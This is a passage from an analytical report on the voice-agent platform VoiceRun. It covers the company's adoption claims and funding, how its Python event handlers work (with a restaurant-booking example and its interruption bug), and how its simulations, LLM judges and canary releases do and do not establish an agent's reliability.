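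The claim became firmer as other companies repeated it. In July 2025, Pandey (2025) wrote in the opening summary of *200+ AI Agents Statistics* that 85% of enterprises were already "using" agents, but in the main text that they were only "expected to be using" them. Pandey also reported that 12% of organisations had deployed agents at scale. The same month, Ramachandran (2025), in *AI Agents in Business*, repeated the 85% figure alongside a forecast from the consulting firm Deloitte that only 25% of companies using generative AI would start pilots of autonomous agents in 2025. After VoiceRun's launch, Speech Technology's *VoiceRun Launches Voice AI Platform with $5.5 Million Seed Round* repeated the figure without the date, so readers could not see that the deadline had passed.

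It is not certain that VoiceRun took the number from any of these pages, but nobody who published it appears to have measured it.

Several surveys did ask companies what they were doing. Multimodal, an AI vendor, gives the details of one by the accounting and consulting firm PwC, and TechIntelPro reports one by the software review site G2. Zapier, which sells automation software, ran its own survey in 2025 and again in 2026. Together with Gartner's two surveys, they give very different answers depending on the question:

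| Survey | People asked | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC, April 2025 | 308 senior US executives | Already using AI agents | 79% |
| G2, August 2025 | 1,035 leaders at companies that sell to or buy from other businesses | Agents in production | 57% |
| Gartner, September 2025 | Leaders responsible for business software | Considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents | 15% |
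| Gartner, October 2025 | Marketing technology leaders | Piloting agents or already using them | 81% |
| Zapier, 2025 | Enterprise leaders | Using or testing agents | 72% |
| Zapier, 2025 | Enterprise leaders | Agents in production | 40% |
| Zapier, 2026 | More than 500 enterprise leaders | Using or testing agents | 88% |
| Zapier, 2026 | More than 500 enterprise leaders | Agents in production | 71% |

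If a trial counts as use, the forecast was only slightly too high for 2025, and Zapier's figure had passed it by 2026. If only regular service counts, 40% to 57% of companies were using agents in 2025, and Zapier's 2026 figure was still below 85%. The share is smaller still if an agent must work alone, since only 30% of leaders in Zapier's 2026 survey whose organisations used agents said the agents handled most of their tasks without human help.

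Much of the spread comes from different uses of the word "agent". In August, Gartner (2025) complained about "agentwashing", or calling assistants agents when they cannot operate without human input. Respondents who did this would push the totals up. Vendors also have a commercial interest in high figures, but the rise between Zapier's two surveys is too large to dismiss for that reason.

None of these figures is about voice agents. Most of the surveys would count a company as using agents if its programmers had an AI coding assistant, even if it never used AI to answer calls. The 85% figure therefore gives little support to VoiceRun's argument, even on the reading that makes it nearly true. Gartner's findings on security and trust would have supported VoiceRun's point about control much better.

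### How large the round was

Eight days after VoiceRun's announcement, LiveKit, which VoiceRun names as a competitor, announced that it had raised $100 million at a $1 billion valuation. Index Ventures led the round, which was about 18 times the size of VoiceRun's.

Funding at two other companies gives some context for VoiceRun's $5.5 million. Axios (2024) reported in December 2024 that Hamming.ai, which makes a platform for testing voice agents, had raised a seed round. Boson AI, founded by the former Amazon scientist Alex Smola, develops speech-to-speech models. Fortune (2026) gives the total Boson raised in its first three years, so that figure is not comparable with a single round.

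| Company | Main product | Money raised | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveKit | Framework and network for voice agents | $100 million | Series C round, January 2026 |
| Boson AI | Speech-to-speech models | $70 million | All funding up to July 2026 |
| VoiceRun | Platform for building and running voice agents | $5.5 million | Seed round, January 2026 |
| Hamming.ai | Testing platform for voice agents | $3.8 million | Seed round, December 2024 |

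LiveKit's round should be much larger than a seed round, because a Series C is a later stage of funding for a company whose product is already widely used. Hamming.ai is the fairer comparison. VoiceRun raised about 45% more than Hamming, but it had a broader product to build, since testing, Hamming's whole product, was only part of one of VoiceRun's three layers.

Assuming an employee costs $250,000 a year including taxes and benefits, $5.5 million pays for 11 people for two years, with nothing left for computing or phone lines. Customer revenue would make the money last longer, but forward-deployed engineers would use it up quickly, because an engineer working full-time with one customer can't work with another. VoiceRun could operate on this scale partly because it used other companies' models and didn't have to pay to train its own, at least until it released a speech recognition model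 in August 2026.

The funding gap matters most for RRE's argument that VoiceRun is infrastructure. VoiceRun's *Announcements* lists the firm's post about the investment, whose title calls VoiceRun "The Infrastructure Layer for the Voice AI Revolution". Larger networks tend to have an advantage in infrastructure because they can spread fixed costs over more calls and negotiate better prices with carriers. LiveKit, with its billions of calls a year, already had that advantage. VoiceRun also had competition in selling control, since Boson lets enterprises run its models in their own data centres.

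VoiceRun's choice of customers may be its best chance of growing on so little money. It targets companies whose software other businesses already use, such as the makers of table-management systems for restaurants. One of these makers could build a single voice agent and offer it to every restaurant on its system, so one contract and a few weeks of an engineer's time might put VoiceRun on hundreds of phone lines.

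## How an agent is written in code on VoiceRun

An agent on VoiceRun is a Python program with one central function, the handler. Each time something happens on the call, such as the caller finishing a sentence, VoiceRun runs the handler and passes it a short description of what happened, called an event. The handler responds with events of its own, which make VoiceRun speak, play a recording or transfer the call.

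### Events in and events out

VoiceRun lists four common input events. A start event arrives when the session begins, and a stop event arrives when it ends. A text event contains the transcript of what the caller just said. A timeout event means the caller has been silent for a while.

The handler returns its own events with `yield`, a Python keyword that gives back one result without ending the function, so it can say "One moment", look something up and then give the answer. VoiceRun processes these output events in order. If the handler yields a sentence and then a transfer, the caller hears the whole sentence before the transfer starts. Other output events play an audio file, insert a pause, start hold music or end the call.

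The handler can also start a second phone call while the first caller stays on the line. A restaurant's agent could ring the manager about a party of 30, pass on the details and ask the carrier to join the two lines. VoiceRun may refuse to place the second call, for instance if its customer has run out of credit. The handler then receives an event with the error and has to tell the caller, who would otherwise keep waiting for the manager.

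### What lasts between events

VoiceRun runs the handler function afresh for each event, so information from earlier events has to be stored between runs. Programmers can store this session data, such as the caller's name, in the context, an object described in VoiceRun's *Context Reference*, and read it back later in the same call.

The context also contains variables, settings that apply to every call, such as the number of the restaurant's front desk. Passwords and access keys reach the handler the same way, but VoiceRun keeps their values out of its stored configuration and logs. If a key is missing, the handler gets an empty value instead of an error, so a misspelt name could go unnoticed until a booking fails on a live call.

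VoiceRun provides a transcript and, when a caller interrupts the agent, cuts it to what the caller heard. A simple agent can send this transcript straight to an LLM. An agent that uses tools needs a fuller history, because the transcript leaves out tool calls and their results. VoiceRun supplies a function that trims the last message in that history to the part the caller heard. The function treats "$8.99" and "eight dollars and ninety-nine cents" as the same words, and if the message and the transcript differ too much, it leaves the decision to the programmer.

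Slow jobs can run as background tasks while the conversation continues. A task has 30 seconds to run by default, and new speech from the caller does not cancel it unless the programmer sets it to.

The handler doesn't have to use an LLM, though most will. In VoiceRun's *Guides*, one sample streams the LLM's reply a sentence at a time. Another lets the LLM call tools for up to ten rounds. That sample waits for each complete response, which makes the code simpler but is slower than streaming.

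### A restaurant booking in code

The handler below takes a booking for an imaginary restaurant. It includes the rule that groups of eight or more can come after six o'clock only if they order the set menu.

```python
from primfunctions.context import Context
from primfunctions.events import (
    Event, StartEvent, StopEvent, TextEvent, TextToSpeechEvent,
    TimeoutEvent, TransferSessionEvent,
)
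from restaurant import BookingError, read_request, reserve

VOICE = "rachel"

def say(text):
    return TextToSpeechEvent(text=text, voice=VOICE)

async def handler(event: Event, context: Context):
    if isinstance(event, StartEvent):
        yield say("Harbour Kitchen. What time, and for how many?")

    elif isinstance(event, TextEvent):
        if context.get_data("reference"):
            yield StopEvent(closing_speech="Goodbye.", voice=VOICE)
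            return

        request = await read_request(context.get_transcript())
        if request is None:
            yield say("Sorry, what time, and for how many?")
            return
        if request.people >= 8 and request.hour >= 18 and not request.set_menu:
            yield say("After six, large groups need the set menu. Is that all right?")
            return

        yield say("One moment.")
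        try:
            booking = await reserve(request, context.variables.get("BOOKING_KEY"))
        except BookingError:
            yield TransferSessionEvent(
                phone_number=context.variables.get("FRONT_DESK"),
                closing_speech="I can't book that, so I'll put you through.",
                voice=VOICE,
            )
            return
        context.set_data("reference", booking.reference)
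        yield say(f"You have a table for {request.people} at {booking.time}.")

    elif isinstance(event, TimeoutEvent):
        if event.data.get("count") == 2:
            yield say("Are you still there?")
```

The restaurant's programmers write `read_request` and `reserve`. The first asks an LLM to find the time, the number of people and any agreement to the set menu in the transcript, and returns nothing if the time or number is missing. The second sends the booking to the reservation system and raises an error if that fails. A successful call produces these events:

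| Event in | What it contains | Events out |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing | Speech: "Harbour Kitchen. What time, and for how many?" |
| Text | "A table for four tonight at seven" | Speech: "One moment." Then, once the reservation system has replied, speech: "You have a table for 4 at seven." |
| Text | "Lovely, thanks" | Stop, with the closing words "Goodbye." |
| Stop | Nothing | None |

If the reservation fails, the second row ends with a transfer event instead of the confirmation. The transfer is "cold", so whoever answers gets no spoken introduction. According to VoiceRun's *Relay Mode (Bring Your Own Agent)*, which covers agents on a customer's own server, a transfer counts as successful once the carrier accepts it, even if nobody answers. The same probably applies here, so the restaurant would need voicemail on that line.

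In this design the LLM only reads the request, and ordinary code decides whether to book. As long as the LLM gets the details right, the code applies the rule about large groups every time. The alternative is to give the LLM the reservation system as a tool and explain the rule in its instructions. That would work better when a caller changes her mind, but the LLM might not apply the rule.

The example is too short for real use. A caller who says "Actually, make it five" after the confirmation hears "Goodbye", and one who refuses the set menu hears the same question again. A few more lines of code would fix each omission. The handler also has a more serious bug that appears only when a caller speaks at the wrong moment.

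### When the caller speaks out of turn

New speech cancels a handler that is still running. Suppose the caller says "thanks" after "One moment", while `reserve` is waiting for a reply. If the reservation system has already received the request, it will complete the booking, but VoiceRun will have stopped the handler before it could save the booking reference.

VoiceRun then runs the handler again for the word "thanks". The session data has no booking reference, and the transcript still contains a full request for four people at seven, so the handler books a second table. The transfer to a colleague does not prevent this, because a cancelled function does not raise a booking error.

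One possible fix is to yield an event that disables the caller's input before the booking starts. Input stays off until the handler finishes or turns it back on. But unless the programmer has also configured an input delay, VoiceRun still accepts key presses while input is off, and a key press cancels the handler just as speech does. A caller might press a key accidentally by touching the screen with their cheek.

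A background task is safer, since speech does not cancel it by default. The handler would first save a note that a booking is under way, so that the next run does not start another. The programmer could also send VoiceRun's session identifier with the booking and have the reservation system reject duplicates. The task may still not finish if the caller hangs up early. VoiceRun's documentation describes a 30-second period after the call in which such tasks can finish, but still lists it as planned.

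Programmers can also mark a sentence as non-interruptible, which is useful for a notice that the restaurant is recording the call. According to the November 2025 version of VoiceRun's *Event Reference & Usage*, the caller's input waits until such a sentence has finished. Marking "One moment" as non-interruptible would therefore protect the booking for only about a second. Long protected sentences also annoy callers, who have to wait for the agent to finish before they can correct a mistake.

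#### Key presses

A key press reaches the handler as a text event with a label that distinguishes it from speech. VoiceRun advises programmers to check the label before sending the text to an LLM, which would otherwise treat a "1" as something the caller said. The booking handler above lacks this check, so an accidental key press would make it try to read the request again.

VoiceRun can also combine speech and key presses into one input. If the agent asks a caller to press 1 to confirm, the caller may say "yes" and press the key at almost the same time. If the handler for "yes" is still running, VoiceRun delivers "yes 1", and a program that looks for exactly "1" would miss the confirmation. VoiceRun has also seen a single press arrive as "*5" on live calls, and it recommends using the last digit in the text when the program expects only one.

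Longer numbers need more care because every key press arrives as a separate event. Entering a ten-digit phone number can run the handler ten times, and each press cancels any work that the previous one started. The handler should save each digit immediately and wait until it has all ten before starting any slow work.

The same rule causes trouble when the agent has to press keys itself, for example in a supplier's phone menu. The handler receives "press 1 for orders" and starts working out which key to press. If the recording continues with "press 2 for accounts", VoiceRun treats that as new speech and cancels the handler before it can press anything. VoiceRun advises trying again if the menu repeats.

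#### Silence

By default, the handler receives a timeout event after every five seconds of silence. Each event includes a count of consecutive timeouts, which resets when the caller speaks. VoiceRun ends the session after 20 timeouts in a row, or about 100 seconds at the default setting.

That limit gives a caller plenty of time to find a diary, as long as the agent stays quiet. The booking handler asks "Are you still there?" only once, at the second timeout. VoiceRun's own example asks at every timeout from the third onward, so a caller who put the phone down for a minute would hear the question every five seconds.

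Counting silence is also an unreliable way to enforce a deadline, because messages from other software can reset the count. An agent that must give up after two minutes should instead store its start time and check the clock.

### Code or a visual builder

The booking handler supports Leonard's point about the "long tail" of small needs that visual tools miss. Its rule about large groups takes one condition and one sentence, and the restaurant can add it the same afternoon. VoiceRun's *Voice agent platforms for developers* calls this treating an agent's behaviour "like software instead of a configuration exercise".

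Some needs in the long tail have little to do with code. For example, a restaurant's callers may speak a strong regional dialect. A handler can choose a local-sounding voice from any of 11 outside providers or switch the recognition language during the call, but it can't make up for the lack of an STT model that recognizes the dialect. A visual builder with a suitable model would serve those callers better than a code platform without one.

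VoiceRun also argues that code suits coding agents. The reasoning is sound but limited. A coding agent can read a text file, change it, run it and compare versions, but would find it much harder to work on a flow that exists only in a vendor's editor.

The coding agent may still get the code wrong. *Voice agent skills for coding assistants* (Dwyer and Hindman, 2026), a LiveKit product post, says that a request to build a voice agent sometimes works, sometimes almost works and sometimes produces something that doesn't run. It attributes this to the difficulty of real-time systems, code libraries that keep changing, and models whose training ended months earlier. Coding models have improved since the post was written in February, but a model cannot have learned a library change that came after its training, so it needs the current documentation. The double booking is a different sort of error,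 because the code runs properly until someone says "thanks" too soon. A simulated call could reveal it, but only if the simulated caller interrupts at that point.

Other companies also offer both. LiveKit's *Announcing Agent Builder* presents its builder as "a pathway to code", with tools to help developers move from a prototype to a full program. According to ElevenLabs' *Swift SDK v4*, programmers can define an agent's settings, tools and workflow in code, send them to the company's platform and retrieve them again. A coding agent can work on those files too. The coding-agent argument therefore applies to any platform that stores agents as text, not just VoiceRun.

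#### Who can change the agent

The most obvious drawback of code is that somebody has to write it. VoiceRun's *Quick Start Guide* requires Python and a command-line tool, and lists seven commands to run before the first test call. This would be routine for a programmer, but a restaurant manager would probably not finish the installation.

VoiceRun's *6 Best Speech To Text APIs For Voice Agents In 2026* lists the company's own drawbacks alongside those of its competitors, including that "there is no no-code path" and that buyers have to adopt the wider VoiceRun workflow. VoiceRun has also advertised a way to build a demo from a single sentence, but it tells users to continue in their own code and programming tools afterwards.

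A manager who notices that the agent's question about the set menu confuses callers could reword it herself in a visual builder. On VoiceRun, she has to ask a programmer to edit the file, upload it and make a new release, so a five-minute change could take a week if the company's software team is busy.

A programmer can reduce the problem by moving opening hours, greetings and group limits out of the handler. Variables are a poor place for them because VoiceRun fixes their values at each release. A database with a simple form would let the manager make changes at any time, but she could change only what the programmer had put on the form. Leonard makes much the same complaint about visual builders.

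Writing an agent in code also gives the customer more ways to make mistakes. The maker of a visual builder can solve the double-booking problem once, inside its reservation box, for every restaurant that uses it. On VoiceRun, each customer's programmers have to know that speech cancels the handler. VoiceRun's forward-deployed engineers can provide that knowledge, and its *Autonomous Voice AI for Enterprise* promises that they will also keep the agent running after launch. This helps a company that is short of programmers but leaves it dependent on VoiceRun's.

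Code is the better choice for a company that makes reservation software, because it already employs programmers and can spread their work over hundreds of restaurants with unusual rules. An independent restaurant with ordinary opening hours would do better with a visual builder, even if it has to do without the rule about groups of eight.

### What owning the code means

A customer leaving VoiceRun could mostly keep the booking example's `read_request` and `reserve` functions and the wording of each sentence. But they would have to rewrite the code that handles events, which all come from VoiceRun's library, `primfunctions`, and the code that uses the session data, variables and transcript, which all come from its context object.

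Some of the dependence is harder to see. If `read_request` reaches the LLM through VoiceRun's interface, the programmer also has to replace that connection. VoiceRun can hold the account with the LLM provider too, which is convenient at first, but a customer that leaves must open its own. The handler also relies on new speech cancelling it. On another platform the old run might continue alongside the new one, so the restaurant would have to test every interruption again, even where the code looked the same.

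The handler depends on VoiceRun's software even when that software runs in the customer's own cloud.

Relay mode gives the customer much more independence because the agent's logic runs on the customer's own server, while VoiceRun handles the phone line, STT, TTS and turn-taking. When a call begins, VoiceRun connects to that server and uses text messages to signal that the caller has started speaking, deliver the transcript, and signal that the turn is over. The server sends back the words to speak. If the caller interrupts, VoiceRun stops the speech and reports which words had played.

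An agent in relay mode doesn't need the handler or VoiceRun's event library, and the customer can write it in any programming language. That matters because the handlers in VoiceRun's guides are all in Python, although its *Platform Comparisons* advertises business logic in "Python or TypeScript". Twilio has a similar service, ConversationRelay, which sends transcribed speech to a customer's server and reads the replies aloud. Moving an agent between the two would require adapting the messages, but most of the program could stay the same.

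To have this freedom, the customer must run a reliable server that is reachable from the public internet, which is part of the work VoiceRun otherwise offers to do for its customers. The customer can name a backup, but VoiceRun tries it only if the initial connection fails, so if the server crashes during a call, the agent drops out of the call. VoiceRun also does not check the server's address before a live session. If the address contained a typo and no backup worked, the first caller would hear an apology before the line went dead.

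### What changed after January 2026

When VoiceRun launched, its January 2026 developer guide already described the handler, its four main input events, session data and background tasks. A programmer who learned the system then would recognise it now. Most of the changes give the handler more control over a phone call:

| Feature | Documentation from November 2025 to January 2026 | Documentation in late 2026 |
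|---|---|---|
| Key presses | No mention in the event list | Text events with their own label |
| Silence | Timeout after five seconds | Five seconds by default, but adjustable |
| Outbound calls | A separate request to VoiceRun's web service | Also from a handler during a live phone call |
| Settings | Variables for an environment or organisation | Variables fixed with each release, with separate references to secrets |
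| Background tasks | Started from the handler, with no documented time limit | A 30-second default limit and a choice of whether speech cancels them |

The key-press support matters most for the kinds of customer VoiceRun wants, such as banks and insurers. They often ask callers to type an account number, which is more reliable than having a speech-to-text model recognise spoken digits.

The software around the handler has changed quickly. According to PyPI (2026), the public index of Python packages, the latest version of VoiceRun's command-line tool at the time of the launch was 0.2.7. Version 1.0.0 followed on 18 February, and there were 24 more releases in April. Frequent releases are normal for a young product, and many of these may have been small fixes, but they still make work for customers, who have to decide which updates to install, and for coding agents that learned an older version.

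Customers who own their agent's code may still have to edit it when VoiceRun changes its interface. For example, the documented name of the noise setting has changed from `noise_reduction` to `noise_reduction_type`, so a handler that uses the old name may need an edit. Some newer speech controls require version 0.1.106 or later of VoiceRun's developer library. By convention, a version number below 1.0 means the interface may still change.

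VoiceRun keeps some older code working. Handlers can still start a second call with the earlier form of the instruction, which names an agent and an environment. In March the company released versions 0.2.8 and 0.2.9 of the command-line tool a day after version 1.3.1, which suggests some customers had not yet moved to the newer version.

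## How agents are tested, judged and released

Suppose the restaurant's programmer fixes the double booking by moving the reservation into a background task. She then has to get the change from her laptop to the restaurant's phone line without breaking anything else. VoiceRun's command-line tool has a command for each stage, and its *Development* lists them in order.

### From a laptop to a test release

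The first command, `vr validate`, checks that the handler exists and that the configuration files have the right structure. It doesn't check most of the values in those files, so a setting outside its permitted range passes this check and fails at release. Next, `vr test` runs the programmer's own automated tests. She might replace the reservation system with a dummy and check that the agent asks the question about the set menu for a group of nine at seven o'clock. Only enterprise customers can currently run tests that call an LLM, and they need their own account with the model provider.

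`vr push` uploads the code, which doesn't affect callers yet. `vr release staging` then creates a release, a fixed snapshot of the code and its settings, in a separate test environment. According to VoiceRun's *Project Management*, the code in a release never changes, so existing releases keep running the old version after the programmer uploads a newer one. The tool warns her if the files on her laptop differ from those she last uploaded, because the release would run the uploaded ones.

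The test environment needs its own key to a test copy of the reservation system. Otherwise, every test call could book a real table.

She can now talk to the release through `vr debug`, which shows the timing of each event, or give the tool a list of lines to send. The tool normally waits for the agent to finish responding before it sends the next line, so a script is useful for checking the set menu rule but is a poor test of a caller who says "thanks" too soon.

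### A program that plays the caller

`vr simulate` has a speech-to-speech model play a customer. The programmer writes instructions for the caller and can request up to 100 calls at a time. This file would test her fix:

```yaml
apiVersion: voicerun/v1
kind: Simulation
metadata:
  name: thanks-too-soon
spec:
  systemPrompt: |
    You want a table for four tonight at seven.
    When the agent confirms the table, say goodbye.
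  numberOfSimulations: 20
  realism:
    seed: 17
    bargeIn:
      technique: clip
      phrases: ["Thanks."]
      probability: 0
      atSecs: [9]
```

By default, the simulated caller connects directly to VoiceRun over the internet. The connection imitates the format of phone audio but involves no carrier, so it suits large batches. In telephone mode, the simulator calls the agent's actual phone number. Calls through VoiceRun's own phone gateway have no carrier charge, but calls through Twilio or Telnyx use the public phone network and cost money. The paid calls also test the carrier's audio conversion, uneven audio delivery and key presses, which the direct connection skips. The tool prompts for confirmation before any telephone run or any batch of more than ten calls.

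VoiceRun's *Declarative Resources* describes the default caller as "unnaturally polite". The caller waits for the agent to finish, and the simulator discards anything the caller says while the agent is talking. The line is also perfectly clean. VoiceRun warns that an agent that handles interruptions badly would pass every such test. The default caller could expose the double booking only if it happened to speak in the silence after "One moment".

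The `realism` settings make the caller less considerate. The caller can interrupt in its own words, or the simulator can insert a recorded phrase, as in the file above. By default, random interruptions start only after the agent has talked for 1.2 seconds, and "One moment" is probably shorter than that, so the file plays "Thanks." nine seconds into the conversation. Nine seconds is a guess. The programmer would have to listen to one call to find the right moment, then try several timings around it because the LLM's speed varies.

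Other settings add café noise, muffle the voice as if the phone were in a pocket, or drop part of the audio. All the `realism` settings require version 1.7.15 or later of the command-line tool.

VoiceRun also says that a run replays exactly if it uses the same seed, the number that determines the simulator's random choices. That should be true of the noise and the recorded phrases, but the models at both ends of the call may still produce different words.

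### How a call gets a score

After each call, VoiceRun runs the evaluators that the programmer has included in the release. It documents three main types:

| Type | What it does | Example for the restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | An LLM grades the call against written criteria | Score from 1 to 5 for resolving the request, with 4 needed to pass |
| Extraction | An LLM picks out facts | Party size and time |
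| Deterministic | A fixed rule checks the record of the call, without an LLM | The agent said "goodbye" |

The first type, LLM-as-a-judge, can grade things that no simple rule covers, such as whether the agent was polite to someone who refused the set menu. The programmer chooses whether the judge reads a plain transcript or the full log of events. The default model is OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

A judge with only the transcript would miss the double booking. The caller asks for a table, says "thanks" a little early and hears a confirmation, which looks like a good call. A deterministic evaluator would miss it too, because its documented rules can check whether an event happened but not how many times.

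OpenAI's guide to testing agents built on its GPT-Live voice models also uses a restaurant example. The test passes only if the booking system contains exactly one reservation after the call, whatever the agent said. VoiceRun's customer could also count the bookings in its test system after each batch.

The judge also misses recognition errors, such as "five" for "four", because they are already in the transcript it reads. In a simulation, the programmer knows that the caller wanted four and can put that in the judge's instructions, but on a live call nobody knows the right answer in advance. Pipecat recommends similar instructions for its own testing tool, whose judge receives the agent's tool calls but not their results.

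VoiceRun lets customers skip grading calls that are too short. In one of its examples, a call must have three completed turns and last 30 seconds to be graded. This saves money, but the scores leave out callers who give up in the first 20 seconds, who may be the unhappiest. VoiceRun records each skipped call with the reason, so a customer can at least count them.

The programmer needs to check that VoiceRun has graded the simulated calls before she relies on the results. The `--wait` option holds the simulation command until the calls have finished, for up to ten minutes, but VoiceRun grades them afterwards, so a script that releases new code as soon as the command ends could do so before any grades exist. An evaluator can also fail if its model doesn't belong to the chosen provider, and VoiceRun reports this only when the first call needs a grade.

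### From a few live calls to all of them

For live calls, the programmer creates a release in the production environment and adds it to an entrypoint, VoiceRun's name for the phone number or other address that callers reach. The entrypoint holds a list of weighted releases, and VoiceRun picks one for each call. A canary release gets a small weight at first, so a fault affects only some callers. She can also route particular phone numbers to the new release so the restaurant's staff can try it before customers do.

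VoiceRun describes `--weight 25` as a 25% canary, but the option adds the new release without changing the old one's weight. If the old weight is 100 and VoiceRun treats weights as proportions, the new release gets 25 of every 125 calls, or 20%. Running the command without a weight replaces the entrypoint's whole list and moves all traffic to the new release. The home page shows `--weight 100` for this step, but according to the documentation, that would leave the older releases in place. Programmers can avoid both problems by editing the list directly, for example by setting the weights to 90 and 10.

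The same evaluators score live calls. VoiceRun also offers custom metrics, such as completed bookings, and A/B experiments that show whether the difference between two variants is statistically significant. A later product, VoiceScore, extends the grading to calls that human staff answer.

A canary quickly reveals an agent that has stopped booking tables, but a doubling of rare errors could take a week or more to confirm. Suppose a line gets 400 calls a day, the old release fails on 2% of them and the new one on 4%. With a quarter of the traffic, the new release would take 100 calls and fail about four times on its first day. But the old release would also fail four or more times in 100 calls on about one day in seven.

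### What nine passes can show

VoiceRun's home page advertises the platform with a batch of simulations and the result "9/9 simulated calls passed". This is not the record of a real test, but a programmer could easily get the same result and feel ready to release.

Nine straight passes are weak evidence that an agent is reliable, because an agent that fails on 28% of calls would still have about a 5% chance (0.72⁹) of passing nine in a row. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate compatible with *n* straight passes is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Both calculations assume that the calls are independent and that the judge is always right.

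| Passes in a row | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

To show a failure rate below 1%, the programmer needs 299 consecutive passes, which takes three batches because VoiceRun limits each batch to 100 calls. Three passes rule out only failure rates above 63%, though Pipecat advises developers that one run "proves little and three are a real check".

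The calls also have to vary. Three hundred calls requesting a table for four at seven would provide little evidence of how the agent handles large groups or cancellations. The calls would also share patterns from the one model that generated them, so their failures would be less independent than the formula assumes.

The judge can also make mistakes. If it caught only 60% of failed calls and never failed a good one, nine passes would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 47%, and the programmer would need 498 straight passes to show a rate below 1%.

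False alarms, by contrast, make an agent look worse than it is. If the judge wrongly fails 5% of good calls, a perfect agent would still have a 37% chance of at least one failure in nine calls, and it would almost never get 299 passes in a row. With such a judge, the programmer can't simply require every call to pass.

She can instead have people grade a sample of calls and use it to measure the judge. If the judge catches a share *s* of the bad calls and wrongly fails a share *a* of the good ones, the true failure rate is

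(share the judge failed − *a*) / (*s* − *a*).

If the judge fails 90% of bad calls (*s*) and 5% of good ones (*a*), and it fails 12 calls in a batch of 100, the estimated true failure rate is about 8%. This estimate is uncertain because both the batch and the sample of human-graded calls are limited in size. When bad calls are rare, the human-graded sample must be large to include enough of them to measure *s*.

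### How reliable the judges are

*Testing the Testers*, by Andrés and colleagues, gives some idea of what *s* and *a* look like in commercial products. People applied five yes-or-no checks to each of its 60 conversations, and the share of favourable answers ranged from 76.7% to 95.0% depending on the check. The paper's accuracy and F1 scores (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms) imply that about 247 of the 300 answers were favourable. A judge that approved everything would have matched people on about 82% of them, a higher rate than two of the three products achieved, Cekura (75.7%) and Coval (62.7%).

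By the same arithmetic, Evalion's judge, which ranked first, wrongly passed about 20 of the 53 unfavourable results (38%), and Coval's passed about 14 (26%). Coval ranked last mainly because it raised nearly 100 false alarms. The paper's estimate that a weak tool would miss nearly 40% of problems seems mistaken, since the 40% appears to be the share of *good* results that the tool marked as bad. With only 53 unfavourable results, the difference between Evalion's and Coval's miss rates may be due to chance. Even so, it is realistic to assume that a judge catches 60% of failures.

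Other studies have found closer agreement, especially where the criteria are specific. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) gave LLM judges and people the same written criteria for each response and compared 1,712 grades. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Six LLM judges scored from 0.765 to 0.873.

Agreement was lower for *MP-Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents in conversations with several people. Its judge had to decide whether the agent behaved appropriately. On 280 examples, the kappa between the judge and the majority of three human annotators was 0.646. Agreement among the annotators themselves was 0.745 on a related measure. For the restaurant, "the agent repeated the date and time before booking" is therefore a better criterion than "the agent was helpful".

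Some companies began using AI judges on every call before checking them carefully. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) examines two commercial judges that listen to recordings instead of reading transcripts. They rated every evaluated session on eight qualities, although the company had validated them only informally, against single raters on small samples. The study compares them with three human raters on each quality separately, since a judge may be good at rating one and poor at another. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) takes a similar approach with retail and telecom calls, and uses the differences it finds to design a process that combines human and LLM grading.

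### How closely simulated callers match real ones

Andrés and colleagues also tested the products' simulated callers. Each product played the same customers in the same situations. People listened to pairs of recordings without knowing which product had made them, and picked the better one on criteria such as natural speech and keeping to the scenario. Evalion scored 61.0, Coval 48.9 and Cekura 43.0. These scores only compare the products with one another, so they don't show how closely any simulated caller resembled a real customer.

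Two studies from 2026 compared real users with simulated ones on τ-bench, a set of typed customer service tasks in which an agent has to use tools. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* covered 451 real users and 31 LLMs playing users. Agents succeeded more often with the LLMs than with people, an "easy mode" created by the simulation. The LLMs also gave uniformly positive feedback, while people expressed dissatisfaction when they had reason to.

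In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for τ-bench's retail tasks. Simulated users overstated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on the hardest ones. The results were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Changing only the model that played the user moved the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points.

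The two studies differ on whether simulations always overstate an agent's performance, but based on either one, a simulated success rate is not a safe forecast for real calls. The gap between simulated and real results is probably wider for spoken calls, because accents, hesitation and bad lines add differences that don't show up in typed conversations. A company should also use the same model to simulate callers in every test. VoiceRun's default is a preview version of a Gemini model, so Google may well replace it and shift every customer's results.

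Even an unrealistically easy test can show a programmer whether her change has made the agent worse, which is arguably what she mainly wants to know. If the old release passes 95% of the test and the new one passes 60%, something has broken, whatever the true rate on live calls. OpenAI recommends single requests in synthetic speech for this purpose, because the request, the audio and the expected result can stay the same from one version to the next.

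This argument works well for large faults. With 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, about 20 calls to each release are enough to detect a fall from 95% to 60%. Detecting a fall from 95% to 90% would take about 430 calls to each. Neither comparison would reveal a fault that the simulated callers never trigger.

The test also has to stay the same. VoiceRun stores the simulations and evaluators inside each release, so a programmer can change the agent and an evaluator together and then be unable to tell which change affected the score.

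### Closing the loop with coding agents

VoiceRun wants coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex to do most of this work, with or without a developer supervising. FounderLodge's *VoiceRun* (2026), a startup directory profile, describes closing this loop as the company's "ultimate goal".

VoiceRun's documentation describes the tools for this. The setup command installs instructions for Claude Code and Codex, and each new project contains more. A coding agent can run the debugger without a window, skip the confirmation prompts and read the results as structured data. It can therefore carry out every step the restaurant's programmer did.

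VoiceRun has published one detailed example, *LIVE BY 8:53 PM*, about an unnamed health diagnostics studio with two engineers. On 29 July 2026, one of them told Claude Code to use simulations to produce "recording evidence of a working reschedule flow" and went back to his other work. The first release came at 7.20 pm, and at 8.52 pm the voice agent moved its first appointment. The agent went through 24 releases in 18 hours and had 28 conversations, including 13 real phone calls and 12 simulations.

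The next day, a caller who was running late got only a generic reply. Within about an hour, the voice agent could look up the booking and message the technician. A new deterministic evaluator also checked the log of sent messages whenever the agent claimed to have sent one. These changes followed the loop VoiceRun describes, and few human teams would have made them as quickly.

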